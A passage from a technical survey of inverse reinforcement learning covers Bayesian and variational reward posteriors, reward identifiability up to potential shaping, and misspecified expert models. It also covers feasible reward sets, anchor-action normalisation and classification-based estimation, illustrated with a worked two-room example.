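With the Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate was better than the mean on both measures at every size where both methods produced results. The paper describes the MAP estimate as consistently better, but the mean was always closer to the true weights with the uniform prior. The MAP search was much faster, although it can stop at a local optimum and doesn't measure how uncertain the answer is.

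### Cheaper posteriors

Sampling is slow because the likelihood depends on Q\*, and computing Q\* from a proposed reward means solving a planning problem. A sampler may have to do this thousands of times. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the planning by proposing Q-values and working out the reward:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) maxₐ' Q(s',a')

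If a proposal for the two rooms gives moving a value of 10 and staying a value of 9, the reward is 10 − 9 = 1 for moving and 9 − 9 = 0 for staying. The proposed Q-values give the likelihood directly, and the computed reward gives the prior after correcting for the change of variables. This method suits state-action rewards, which have exactly one entry per Q-value. For state-only rewards, the sampler can propose state values instead.

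The method, ValueWalk, also uses gradients to propose distant but plausible samples. On a grid with 9 states, it took 0.20 seconds per effectively independent sample, compared with 0.86 seconds for PolicyWalk. With 144 states, ValueWalk took 0.77 seconds and PolicyWalk took 246 seconds. On continuous control tasks, training still took 2 to 19 hours.

Variational methods replace sampling with optimisation. They choose a simple family of distributions q(R), usually Gaussian, and look for the member that maximises

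E_q[log P(D|R)] − KL(q(R) ‖ P(R))

The variational objective has one term that rewards fit to the demonstrations and another that penalizes Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) introduces AVRIL, which uses one neural network for the mean and variance of each reward and another for the Q-values, with a penalty that keeps the rewards and Q-values consistent. AVRIL needs no planning loop or access to the environment. The paper applies it to medical records, where trying out policies on patients would be unethical. AVRIL converges in minutes on the control tasks that took ValueWalk hours.

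AVRIL saves time by learning only one set of Q-values, which makes it overconfident about the reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) introduces QVIRL, which instead learns a distribution over Q-values, including their correlations, and derives the reward distribution from it. On 100 random grids, QVIRL's 90 per cent credible intervals contained the true reward of a state 90 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for ValueWalk and 52 per cent for AVRIL. QVIRL also learned from the raw pixels of two Atari games, which no Bayesian IRL method had done before. It scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of IQ-Learn, which gives no distribution over rewards.

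Other recent work covers groups of experts with different goals. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) infers the number of reward types along with the rewards, since a single reward fitted to a mixed group may not describe any of its members. Spreading the sampling over several processors made it up to 4.79 times faster, with some loss of accuracy.

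### Choosing demonstrations

A learner with a posterior can request the most informative demonstrations. In the two-room example, it should ask the expert to start in B, because one move out of B raises the probability that moving is rewarded to 72 per cent, about as high as two moves starting from A would.

In the grid tests of QVIRL, the learner requested up to 30 short demonstrations and chose the starting state for each. QVIRL learned almost as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an upper bound on the expected number of requests before the learner's policy is probably close to optimal.

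An expert who knows that someone is learning may also choose informative actions. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, a conference paper from 2016, model a teacher who picks a trajectory τ with probability proportional to

P(R|τ)^k

where P(R|τ) is the probability that an observer would give to the true reward R after seeing τ, and k controls how strongly the teacher favours clear demonstrations. A cook who is teaching might wash their hands with exaggerated care after touching raw chicken, for example.

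They tested the model on people. In one experiment, participants moved across a grid with three possible goals. For each of two goals, participants had three chances to take a path that made the goal clear early. Those told to show the goal to a partner took such a path 1.82 times on average, against 1.05 for those who only had to reach it. In another experiment, coloured tiles either were safe or carried a penalty. Participants who were teaching visited more kinds of safe tile and often went back and forth over them, averaging 1.38 repeat visits against 0.10 for those who were not teaching.

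A standard maximum-likelihood learner recovered the tile rewards more accurately from the teaching demonstrations, even though it assumed that the participants were simply doing the task. That assumption is still risky because, under the ordinary likelihood, going back and forth over safe tiles could look like a mistake or a preference for moving. When the expert is known to be teaching, the learner can use the teacher's probabilities as the likelihood instead.

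### Rewards inferred from language models

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies Bayesian IRL to language models trained to write less toxic text. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward in that training, so the inferred reward could be compared with a known one. The paper treats each prompt as a state and each completion as an action, with no later steps. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of features that a language model computes from the completion.

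The data are pairs of completions of the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the original. If Δφ is the difference between their features, the likelihood that the expert prefers its own completion is

1/(1 + exp(−β α·Δφ))

where α is the vector of reward weights. Bou and colleagues start with a Gaussian prior and process the data in five rounds, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior. For a model with about a billion parameters, the posterior narrowed in every round and its predictions improved.

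They then used the mean reward to train the original model. The reward from the first round produced repetitive, broken-off text that avoided toxic words but made little sense. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the classifier itself did. This reduction is better evidence for the inferred reward than the narrowing of the posterior, since a poor approximation can also be narrow, as AVRIL's overconfidence shows. The setup is much simpler than most IRL problems because it involves no planning and requires a baseline completion for each prompt.

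*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) adapts AVRIL's objective to align language models, and *X-KD* (2026) adapts it to train one language model on another's outputs.

### Does the prior decide the answer?

More data can't separate two rewards if each action is equally likely under both, as with "being in B gives a reward of 1" and its potential-shaped version. If the prior gives them probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, the posterior will too, even after a million steps. If the prior were reversed, the posterior would be as well, so any preference between the two comes only from the prior.

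In Choi and Kim's grid experiments, replacing the uniform prior with the true one reduced the MAP estimate's error in the reward weights from 4.45 to 0.83 but barely changed the value lost by the policy. Most of the improvement in the reward estimate came from the prior rather than the expert's behaviour, and a real learner seldom knows the true prior.

The argument for Bayesian IRL is that every method has to choose among such rewards, and a posterior at least shows the uncertainty. In one test of ValueWalk, the expert walked to a goal square where the task ended. The posterior, unlike a single estimate, showed that the goal's reward could be positive or mildly negative, because the expert might have wanted to reach the goal or just to escape unpleasant squares. The samples also showed that the goal's reward could be negative only if other rewards were negative too.

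This defence works only if the prior allows for the alternatives. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows that a prior can sometimes identify a quantity that the data alone do not. The posterior may then look precise without showing whether the precision came from the data or the prior. A learner can check this by repeating the analysis with a different prior and seeing which conclusions change.

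Another option is to report the set of possible answers without ranking them. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) develops this approach for economic models and needs no prior on the quantity that the data only partly determine. In IRL, the corresponding set is the feasible reward set. Reporting it avoids an arbitrary preference between the shaped and unshaped rewards, but a learner that has to act in a new environment still needs a way to choose between them.

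## Why one policy fits many action-dependent rewards

A Bayesian learner's prior has to choose between two rewards whenever every action is equally likely under both. For a soft-optimal expert, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found exactly which rewards share a policy in this way. They assume that the learner knows the environment, the discount factor, the temperature λ and the expert's policy π perfectly, as if from unlimited data. Choose any function v of the state and define

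R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s') + v(s)

A reward produces the policy π if and only if it has this form. The function v is the expert's value function under the reward it defines. We therefore cannot infer directly from the expert's behaviour how much the expert values being in any particular state.

### The proof and the count of unknowns

Both halves of the result follow from the soft Bellman equations. If a reward R produces π, then, as in the maximum-likelihood derivation, λ log π(a|s) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s') − V(s). Solving for R gives the formula with v = V, so every reward that produces π fits the formula.

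For the other half, start with any v and define R by the formula. If v were the value function, the Q-values would be λ log π(a|s) + v(s), and the equation for V would give

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(log π(a|s) + v(s)/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σₐ π(a|s) = v(s)

because the probabilities add up to 1. So v solves the equations. They have only one solution, so v is the value function and the resulting policy is π.

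Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. The learner has |S||A| rewards to find. Observing the policy gives it |A| − 1 independent numbers per state, because the action probabilities sum to 1, or |S|(|A| − 1) in total. That leaves |S| unknowns free, one value v(s) for each state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended the result to continuous states and actions.

### Several rewards for the two rooms

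Suppose λ = 1 and the two-room expert takes the better action (moving in A, staying in B) 80 per cent of the time. The logarithms of 0.8 and 0.2 are −0.22 and −1.61. The table gives the rewards for two choices of v, written (v(A), v(B)).

| Action | v = (0, 0) | v = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Move from A to B | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| Stay in B | −0.22 | −0.12 |
| Move from B to A | −1.61 | −0.61 |

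With v = (0, 0), the future value is zero in both rooms, so the Q-values equal the rewards. The expert leaves A with probability e^−0.22/(e^−0.22 + e^−1.61) = 0.8, and stays in B with the same probability.

With v = (0, 1), arriving in B adds 0.9 to the Q-value. In A, moving has a Q-value of −1.12 + 0.9 = −0.22 and staying has −1.61, the same as with v = (0, 0). In B, staying has a Q-value of −0.12 + 0.9 = 0.78 and moving has −0.61. Both Q-values in B are 1 higher than with v = (0, 0), so the probabilities are again 0.8 and 0.2.

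Under the first reward, the expert values the rooms equally and simply likes certain actions. Under the second, leaving A is less pleasant than leaving B, but the expert usually leaves A anyway because B is worth more. A third choice, v = (0, 1.54), gives a reward that depends only on the room, −1.61 in A and −0.07 in B.

If a fault swaps the controls, so that "stay" changes rooms and "move" doesn't, the three rewards lead to different predictions. The expert ends each step in B with probability 20 per cent under the first reward, 60 per cent under the second and 80 per cent under the third. Cao and colleagues connect this problem with an argument the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. People's decision rules change when government policy does, so a model fitted to their past decisions can fail to predict the effect of a new policy.

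A learner can pick one reward by convention. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes log π(a|s), the case v = 0 with λ = 1, as a particularly simple choice. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses a reward by least squares, with weights based on how often the expert visits each state. Neither convention adds evidence about what the expert wants. Learning more about that requires further assumptions or observations, such as the expert's behaviour in a second environment.

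### The link with potential shaping

If Φ = −v, the last two terms of the formula become γ Σ T(s'|s,a) Φ(s') − Φ(s), which is the potential-shaping term averaged over next states. Any two rewards that fit the same soft-optimal policy therefore differ by potential shaping. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving the equivalent result for dynamic discrete choice in 2002.

The older theorem showed that shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment, but it left open whether other reward changes might do so in a particular environment. For rewards R(s,a) and a soft-optimal expert, no other change preserves the expert's policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an analysis limited to R(s,a) misses S'-redistribution, the additional freedom available when rewards also depend on the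 next state.

### A fully optimal expert reveals less

An expert who never makes mistakes leaves a larger set of rewards. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, write the feasible set in a form that makes the comparison easy:

R(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s') − ζ(s,a)

Here ζ(s,a) measures how much worse an action is than the expert's choice. It is zero for the actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. The formula for a soft-optimal expert has the same structure, with ζ(s,a) replaced by −λ log π(a|s), which the learner knows. The learner can therefore tell how bad a mistake is from how often a soft-optimal expert makes it, whereas with an optimal expert it knows only that ζ(s,a) is non-negative.

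In the two rooms, seeing the expert move to B and stay there leaves four numbers in the reward undetermined, namely v(A), v(B) and the penalties for staying in A and leaving B. The penalties affect how the reward ranks other policies. Let v = (0, 0), and suppose the penalties are 1 for staying in A and 100 for leaving B. Starting in A, "always stay" earns −10 and "always move" earns about −474. If the penalties are swapped, the two policies earn −1,000 and about −4.7. Both rewards fit the same optimal behaviour, but they rank these two policies in opposite orders. A soft-optimal expert's behaviour would determine the ranking, because it leaves the reward ambiguous only up to potential shaping, which doesn't affect how policies rank.

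This extra information depends entirely on the assumption that mistakes become less likely as they lose more reward, in exactly the way the model specifies.

### Estimating the whole feasible set

A learner can estimate all the feasible rewards and choose among them later. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how much data this takes when the expert is optimal. They measure the error by the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true sets, which is the largest distance from a reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. The distance between two rewards is their largest difference at any step, state and action.

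In their setting, a task lasts H steps, and the learner can query any state and action to receive a sample of the next state and of the expert's action. They prove that every algorithm needs a number of queries of the order of

H³|S||A| (|S| + log(1/δ)) / ε²

to bring the error below ε with probability 1 − δ. Sampling all states and actions equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many queries, and doubling the length of the task takes eight times as many. For a 5×5 grid with four actions, ten steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 280 million before constant factors, so it is better evidence of how the problem scales than a guide to practice.

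Metelli and colleagues also found that when the reward can depend on the state, action and time step, a small error in the estimated transitions causes only a small error in the feasible set. This is not true of state-only rewards. In their example, the expert's action is slightly more likely to lead to a good state than to a bad one. A slight error in the estimate reverses the comparison, and the learner infers that the expert prefers the bad state. If the reward can depend on the action, a small bonus for that action can offset the error. The same instability occurs if the reward must stay the same over time, or if the expert's action must beat the alternatives by a fixed margin.

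Often the learner can't make queries and has only a fixed dataset. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) therefore proposes learning a subset and a superset of the feasible set instead. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes these as the tightest ones a learner can estimate from offline data.

### Adding imperfect experts

Poiani and colleagues narrow the feasible set by adding worse experts, each with a known limit on how much value it loses compared with the optimal one. In the two rooms, suppose a second expert always stays in A and loses at most 5 in total. The discounted steps add up to 10, so the penalty for staying in A is at most 0.5 per step. The optimal expert alone gave no upper limit on this penalty. An additional expert helps only if it behaves differently from the optimal one, and it helps most if its loss is known to be small.

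Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the optimal expert altogether. If expert k loses at most ε_k, the reward has to satisfy

value of the best policy under R − value of expert k's policy under R ≤ ε_k

for every k. Each inequality converts to linear constraints, so the learner can still use linear programming. A new expert can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards make the unseen optimal policy nearly optimal if some mixture of the experts comes close to its behaviour and their permitted losses are small. A separate theorem requires no expert to be close to optimal. It is enough that every seriously wrong reward violates the limit for at least one expert.

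Two experiments tested this on a 20×20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. In one, expert k knew the first k portals. In the other, each expert knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The table shows how far the true optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps, on a scale where 0 is perfect.

| Experts' knowledge | Method | 1 expert | 20 experts |
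|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum-entropy learner fits a single reward to all the demonstrations, so it tends to reward whatever the experts do often. When each expert knows only one portal, most experts walk past any given portal, and adding more experts hardly helps.

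A test on a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters gave a similar result. The tasks required chains of calls to five arithmetic tools, and each demonstrator could use only one correctly. With five demonstrators, the model trained by the feasible-set method scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75 per cent of the time. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32 per cent, worse than the 50 per cent a constant reward would get.

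The method requires known limits ε_k. A limit that is too small can exclude the true reward, while one that is too large excludes very few rewards. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with large limits and tightening them while checking performance. Their reward set still contains degenerate rewards, such as a constant, so they select the reward that most favours the experts over a poor baseline policy.

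### When the assumed model of the expert is wrong

So far the learner has known how the expert's behaviour depends on the reward, or at least how far each expert falls short of optimal. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study what happens if that model is wrong. The learner picks a reward that would produce the observed policy under the assumed model, but the expert follows a different model. The learned reward might still have the same optimal policies as the true reward, or even rank all policies in the same order. The table shows which errors in the model preserve each of these properties.

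| Assumed expert | Harmless for finding the optimal policies | Harmless for ranking all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | No errors | No errors |
| Action-based, as in early Bayesian IRL | Any error, if the expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Wrong β |
| Soft-optimal | Wrong λ, and others with no simple description | Wrong λ |

Cao and colleagues' formula shows why assuming the wrong temperature λ is harmless. If the learner assumes twice the true temperature, the term λ log π doubles, and the learned reward is twice the true reward plus potential shaping. Neither the scaling nor the shaping changes how the reward ranks policies.

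A learner that assumes the expert is optimal can miss a clear preference. The expert who takes the better action 80 per cent of the time still takes every action in each room some of the time. An optimal expert would do that only if all the actions in a room were equally good, so the learner has to set every penalty to zero and conclude that the expert has no preference.

Confusing the two models of a noisy expert can also cause errors. Suppose one door gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while another gives nothing and leads to a room with ten exits that also give nothing. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, a soft-optimal expert values the choice of exits at 0.9 log 10 ≈ 2.07, so it takes the second door about 75 per cent of the time. A learner using the action-based model would wrongly infer that the second door leads to more reward.

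These models all need the correct discount factor. Suppose that γ is 0.9 for the 80 per cent expert but the learner assumes 0.8. Choosing v = (0, −20) then gives rewards of −1.61 for staying in A, 15.78 for leaving A, −4.22 for staying in B and −21.61 for leaving B. With γ = 0.8, these rewards reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly. With the true factor of 0.9, staying in A is worth −16.1, while moving to B and staying there is worth −22.2. An agent optimising this reward would therefore go to A and stay there, which is the opposite of what the expert prefers.

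Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly correct policies, contrary to what they presumed in 2022. They measure the distance between rewards from 0 to 1, where rewards that rank all policies identically have distance 0. However close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, the distance between the learned and true rewards can be 0.5, which they describe as nearly unrelated rewards. The same holds for slightly wrong transition probabilities, including those a learner estimates from data.

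Small errors in the observed policy can matter as much. An expert who gets 0.01 for being in B ends each step there with probability 50.2 per cent, while one who gets 0.01 for being in A ends each step in B with probability 49.8 per cent. Their preferences are opposite, but telling them apart reliably would take roughly 200,000 observed steps. This example is less worrying than it sounds, because the distance ignores how strong a preference is and these experts hardly care which room they are in.

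The results describe the worst case, which may need extreme rewards. If the learner's discount factor is wrong by only 0.01, v(B) would have to be −200 to produce the same reversal in the two rooms. A learner that rules out such extreme values would avoid the error, unless the true reward is that extreme. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may help, but warn that the restricted set must contain the true reward.

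Another option is to model the expert more accurately. People seem to discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, with a rate that falls as the delay grows, and many avoid risk. Researchers have built both tendencies into IRL. In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced those errors.

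## What extra information fixes an action-dependent reward

Even with the right model of a soft-optimal expert, a learner can't determine the value v(s) of each state from a single policy. It can find these values by observing the expert under other conditions, or by assuming something about the reward. The 80 per cent expert is an example where this choice matters a lot. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this expert leaves 80 per cent of the time when it is in room A, and stays 80 per cent of the time when it is in room B.

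### A second discount factor or environment

The expert's choice in room A reflects what moving pays now and what being in B is worth later:

log(π(move|A)/π(stay|A)) = R(A,move) − R(A,stay) + γ(V(B) − V(A))

The left side is log 4, or 1.39, and many combinations on the right add up to that. A different discount factor changes the weight on the future but not the rewards. Suppose a second expert has the same reward and a discount factor of 0.5. If both experts like leaving A and staying in B, the second expert also does so 80 per cent of the time. If they care only about being in B, where the state-only reward is 1.54 higher than in A, the log-odds fall to 0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77, and the second expert leaves A only 68 per cent of the time.

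Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Two experts share a reward but have different discount factors, γ and γ̃, or different transition probabilities, T and T̃. Their policies determine the reward up to a constant if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) w(s') = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s'|s,a) w̃(s') for every s and a

holds only when w or w̃ is constant. Each side of the equation is a potential-shaping term. One policy determines the reward up to shaping in its own environment, so the only ambiguity left is a change that counts as shaping in both.

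The condition is easy to check because it is a set of |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. In the two rooms, it holds for any two different discount factors and for the fault that swaps the controls. It fails if a timer moves the expert between rooms regardless of what the expert does, because the expert's actions then carry no information about how it values the rooms.

The recovered reward can still be imprecise when the condition is met. If the second expert's discount factor were 0.89 instead of 0.5, the learner would have to distinguish a frequency of 80 per cent from one of 79.75 per cent. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how much the equations magnify small errors in the estimated policies and transitions.

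The theorem assumes a soft-optimal expert, unlike 2016 work by Amin and Singh. Without that assumption, observing the expert in several suitably chosen environments determines a state-only reward up to a constant and a positive scale factor. The scale stays unknown because the expert makes no random mistakes that would show how strong its preferences are.

In practice, a suitable second expert is hard to find, because two people with different discount factors may also have different rewards. Few researchers can rebuild a subject's environment, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such experiments a luxury.

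### Behaviour near a deadline

A task with a fixed number of steps can provide the contrast from a single expert. At the last step, the expert has no future rewards to consider, so its choices reveal the differences in immediate reward between actions. One step earlier, its choices also reflect the value of being in each state with one step left. Comparing the log-odds of the expert's actions at the two steps gives those values.

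If the 80 per cent expert cares only about which room it is in, it heads for B 80 per cent of the time at every step except the last, when it moves half the time. If it likes the actions themselves, it heads for B 80 per cent of the time at the last step too.

Kuno Kim and others proved a result of this kind in 2021 for environments without randomness, and Cao and colleagues extended it to random transitions. The reward for each state and action must stay the same throughout the task, and the learner must know the reward at the end. The expert must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, and its possible action sequences must divide its time between the states in enough different ways. When transitions are not random, a task of d + 1 steps is long enough if the expert can stay put in the starting state and can reach any other state from it within d steps. In the two-room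 example, two steps are enough.

An environment that strictly alternates between day and night states fails the test, because adding c to every daytime reward and subtracting c/γ from every night-time reward doesn't change the expert's choices. The reward is also ambiguous if it can change from step to step. Even when the conditions hold, the learner needs recordings of many separate runs, because the expert's policy depends on the time left.

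### Assuming a state-only reward

A state-only reward cancels when the learner compares two actions. Cao and colleagues show that such a reward exists exactly when some v satisfies

λ log(π(a|s)/π(a₀|s)) = γ Σ (T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a₀)) v(s')

for every state s and action a, where a₀ is any fixed reference action. With many actions there are far more equations than unknowns, so behaviour can contradict the assumption.

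A state-only reward can fit the 80 per cent expert, because the equation gives v(B) − v(A) = 1.39/0.9 = 1.54 in both rooms. If the expert still leaves A 80 per cent of the time but stays in B only 60 per cent of the time, room A again gives 1.54, while room B gives log(0.6/0.4)/0.9 = 0.45. Because these values differ, no state-only reward fits this second expert, however much data the learner collects.

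For such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution of the equations for v, which keeps the reward's dependence on actions small. Here, that v differs by 1.00 between the rooms. The resulting reward is 1.20 higher for being in B than in A, with an extra 0.49 for moving from either room. This plausibly describes someone who prefers B but gets restless. Other rewards fit equally well, though, and this one is chosen for its simplicity.

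Even when a state-only reward exists, it may not be the only one. Two states are linked if the expert could reach either of them in one step from the same state. Cao and colleagues prove that, when transitions are deterministic, behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states. The day-and-night environment fails this condition too, because no state leads to both a day state and a night state.

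When transitions are random, linking all the states may not be enough to identify the reward. Suppose that from any of three rooms, a "safe" action leads to B and a "risky" action leads to A or C with equal probability. The links connect all three rooms. But raising the reward in C by 5 and lowering it in A by 5 doesn't change the expert's behavior, because the expert can't aim for one without an equal chance of the other. So the learner can't tell which of the two rooms the expert prefers. Cao and colleagues' theorem still applies if each state has as many independent actions as possible next states. In this example, adding a third action that leads to A would be enough.

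### What AIRL can recover

AIRL, the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues, relies on the same restriction. To separate the reward from shaping during training, it writes its score for a step as

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

where g and h are neural networks. The claim is that g recovers the expert's reward and h its value function, each up to a constant.

Kang proves this for λ = 1 under four conditions. The true reward and g must depend only on the state, transitions must not be random, the links must connect all states and every state must be a possible next state, and training must converge exactly. At convergence f equals log π(a|s). If g differs from the true reward by δ(s) and h from the true value by Δ(s), then

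δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s') = 0

for every possible step. Two states that the expert can reach from the same state must therefore have the same Δ. The links spread this equality to all states, so Δ is a constant c and δ is (1 − γ)c.

Fu and colleagues called their condition on the environment "decomposability". Cao and colleagues found that it left the role of actions unclear and, on some readings, was too weak to support the claim. For example, random transitions can link every state in an environment with a single action, but an expert with only one action reveals nothing about its reward. Cao and colleagues' corrected version defines the links through actions and also requires enough independent actions.

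Kang shows that each of the four conditions is necessary. If g may depend on the action, any h can produce the same f, and the full shaping ambiguity returns. If transitions are random, f varies with the next state but log π(a|s) does not, so an exact match may be impossible. A later variant removes this mismatch by replacing h(s') with its average under a learned transition model, but it still needs enough independent actions.

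### Anchor actions

Economists usually let rewards depend on actions, and they assume the reward for one "anchor" action in each state to determine the others. The anchor is often doing nothing or keeping the status quo, with its reward set to zero. This method is part of dynamic discrete choice, the economists' version of the soft-optimal model. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with the proof that it works.

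If the anchor action a₀ has a reward of zero, the soft Bellman equations give

V(s) = γ Σ T(s'|s,a₀) V(s') − λ log π(a₀|s)

This is one linear equation per state, and the system has a single solution. Setting v = V in the formula for the feasible set then gives the remaining rewards.

Take "stay" as the anchor for the 80 per cent expert. In room A, V(A) = 0.9V(A) + 1.61, so V(A) = 16.09. In room B, V(B) = 0.9V(B) + 0.22, so V(B) = 2.23. The rewards for moving are then

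R(A,move) = −0.22 + 16.09 − 0.9 × 2.23 = 13.86

R(B,move) = −1.61 + 2.23 − 0.9 × 16.09 = −13.86

On this account, the expert values A far more than B. It leaves A because leaving gives a reward of 13.86, and it stays in B because going back gives a reward of −13.86. The state-only reward implies the opposite preference between the rooms. Using "move" as the anchor gives another answer, in which staying is worth −0.73 in A and 0.73 in B.

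Kang describes an anchor as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, whereas Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". These descriptions are compatible because an anchor is consistent with any soft-optimal policy, so observing a policy can't show that the anchor is wrong. The state-only assumption, by contrast, can be tested and rejected.

A small error in the anchor can also cause a larger error in the inferred rewards. Suppose the true reward is 0 in A and 1.54 in B. Setting the reward for staying in B to zero introduces an error of 1.54 per step, which adds up over all future steps to an error of 1.54/0.1 = 15.4 in V(B). The inferred reward for leaving A is then wrong by 0.9 × 15.4 = 13.86. With the correct rewards for staying in A and B, the same equations recover the true rewards for moving. An anchor is therefore most useful when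 the learner has independent evidence of its reward, such as a known price.

### Predicting behaviour after a change

The table compares four assumptions that each fit the 80 per cent expert's behaviour exactly. For each one, it shows how often the expert would leave A if it ignored future rewards, and how often it would end a step in B if a fault swapped the controls.

| Assumption | Leaves A when γ = 0 | Ends in B with swapped controls |
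|---|---|---|
| Reward depends only on the room | 50% | 80% |
| Rewards in each room average zero | 80% | 20% |
| "Move" has zero reward | 67% | 48% |
| "Stay" has zero reward | Over 99.99% | Almost never |

Any two of these rewards differ by a shaping term under the original transitions and discount factor. If the transitions or discount factor change, the two rewards lead to the same behaviour only if their difference is still a shaping term under the new ones, which is the equation from Cao and colleagues' theorem. Therefore, in an environment different enough to reveal the expert's reward, any reward that is wrong by more than a constant gives a wrong prediction. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that predicting behaviour under arbitrary new dynamics requires knowing the reward up to a constant. A learner that knows the new environment in advance can leave unresolved any ambiguity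 that doesn't affect behaviour in either environment.

We can predict how the expert will respond to some changes without extra information. Suppose every move incurs a penalty of 1, while the transitions and discount factor stay the same. Under all four assumptions, the expert leaves A 74 per cent of the time and stays in B 96 per cent of the time. The penalty changes every candidate reward by the same amount, so the candidates still differ only by shaping. Rawat and Rust cite recent proofs that important classes of predictions are robust to the choice of assumption, although others depend heavily on it.

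The distinction matters to economists because they often have to predict the effects of policies without a close precedent. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark's high tax on new cars, which had varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. The researchers inferred consumers' preferences under the existing tax and simulated the alternatives.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves a similar result, that every feasible reward gives the same difference in value between any two policies if the transitions and discount factor stay fixed. The reward log π(a|s) is therefore enough to compare policies. The learner needs the exact reward only to handle new dynamics or a new discount factor, or to interpret the reward itself.

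### Estimating the reward from data

In 1987, John Rust estimated a model of bus engine replacement by trying many rewards and solving the soft Bellman equations for each one. In 1993, Hotz and Miller avoided this loop by first estimating the action probabilities and then inferring the reward from them. Both methods need the transition probabilities or a good estimate of them, which is hard to get when the state has many dimensions.

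The 2025 paper's method, GenPQR, turns Hotz and Miller's idea into standard machine-learning tasks. It also replaces the anchor with a more general constraint:

Σ μ(a|s) R(s,a) = g(s)

Here μ is a chosen set of weights on the actions, and g(s) is the known weighted average of the rewards in state s. Putting all the weight on one action gives an anchor, and equal weights with g = 0 give the second row of the table. For λ = 1 the method has three steps:

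1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state. Its output is an estimate of π(a|s).
2. Use regression to find the Q function that satisfies Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γE[Q(s',a')], where s' is the next state and a' is drawn using the weights μ.
3. Compute the reward R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ μ(a'|s)Q(s,a') + g(s).

For the 80 per cent expert with "stay" as the anchor, step 2 gives Q(A,stay) = −16.09 and Q(A,move) = −2.23. The difference is 13.86, as before.

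Step 2 can use recorded transitions directly, without a model of the environment. A simple method is to minimise the squared gap between Q(s,a) and a target computed from the one recorded next state. Kang shows that this adds a penalty of γ² times the variance of the next state's value, which distorts the answer even with unlimited data. GenPQR can avoid this by running several regressions in turn, each with a target held fixed from the previous round.

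The known average g can come from a second dataset. For example, a hospital might have records of how patients in each condition fared under existing treatment, but not of which treatment each patient received. Setting μ to the doctors' own policy and g to the average outcome then replaces a guess about one treatment with a measurement. In the paper's experiments, GenPQR recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier neural method that relies on one fixed anchor action. DeepPQR became less accurate when the anchor was rare or there were many actions. In a test with 20 actions, adding a separate sample of outcomes further improved GenPQR's estimates. The method's error bounds apply to the reward that satisfies the constraint, so they don't account for error caused by a false constraint.

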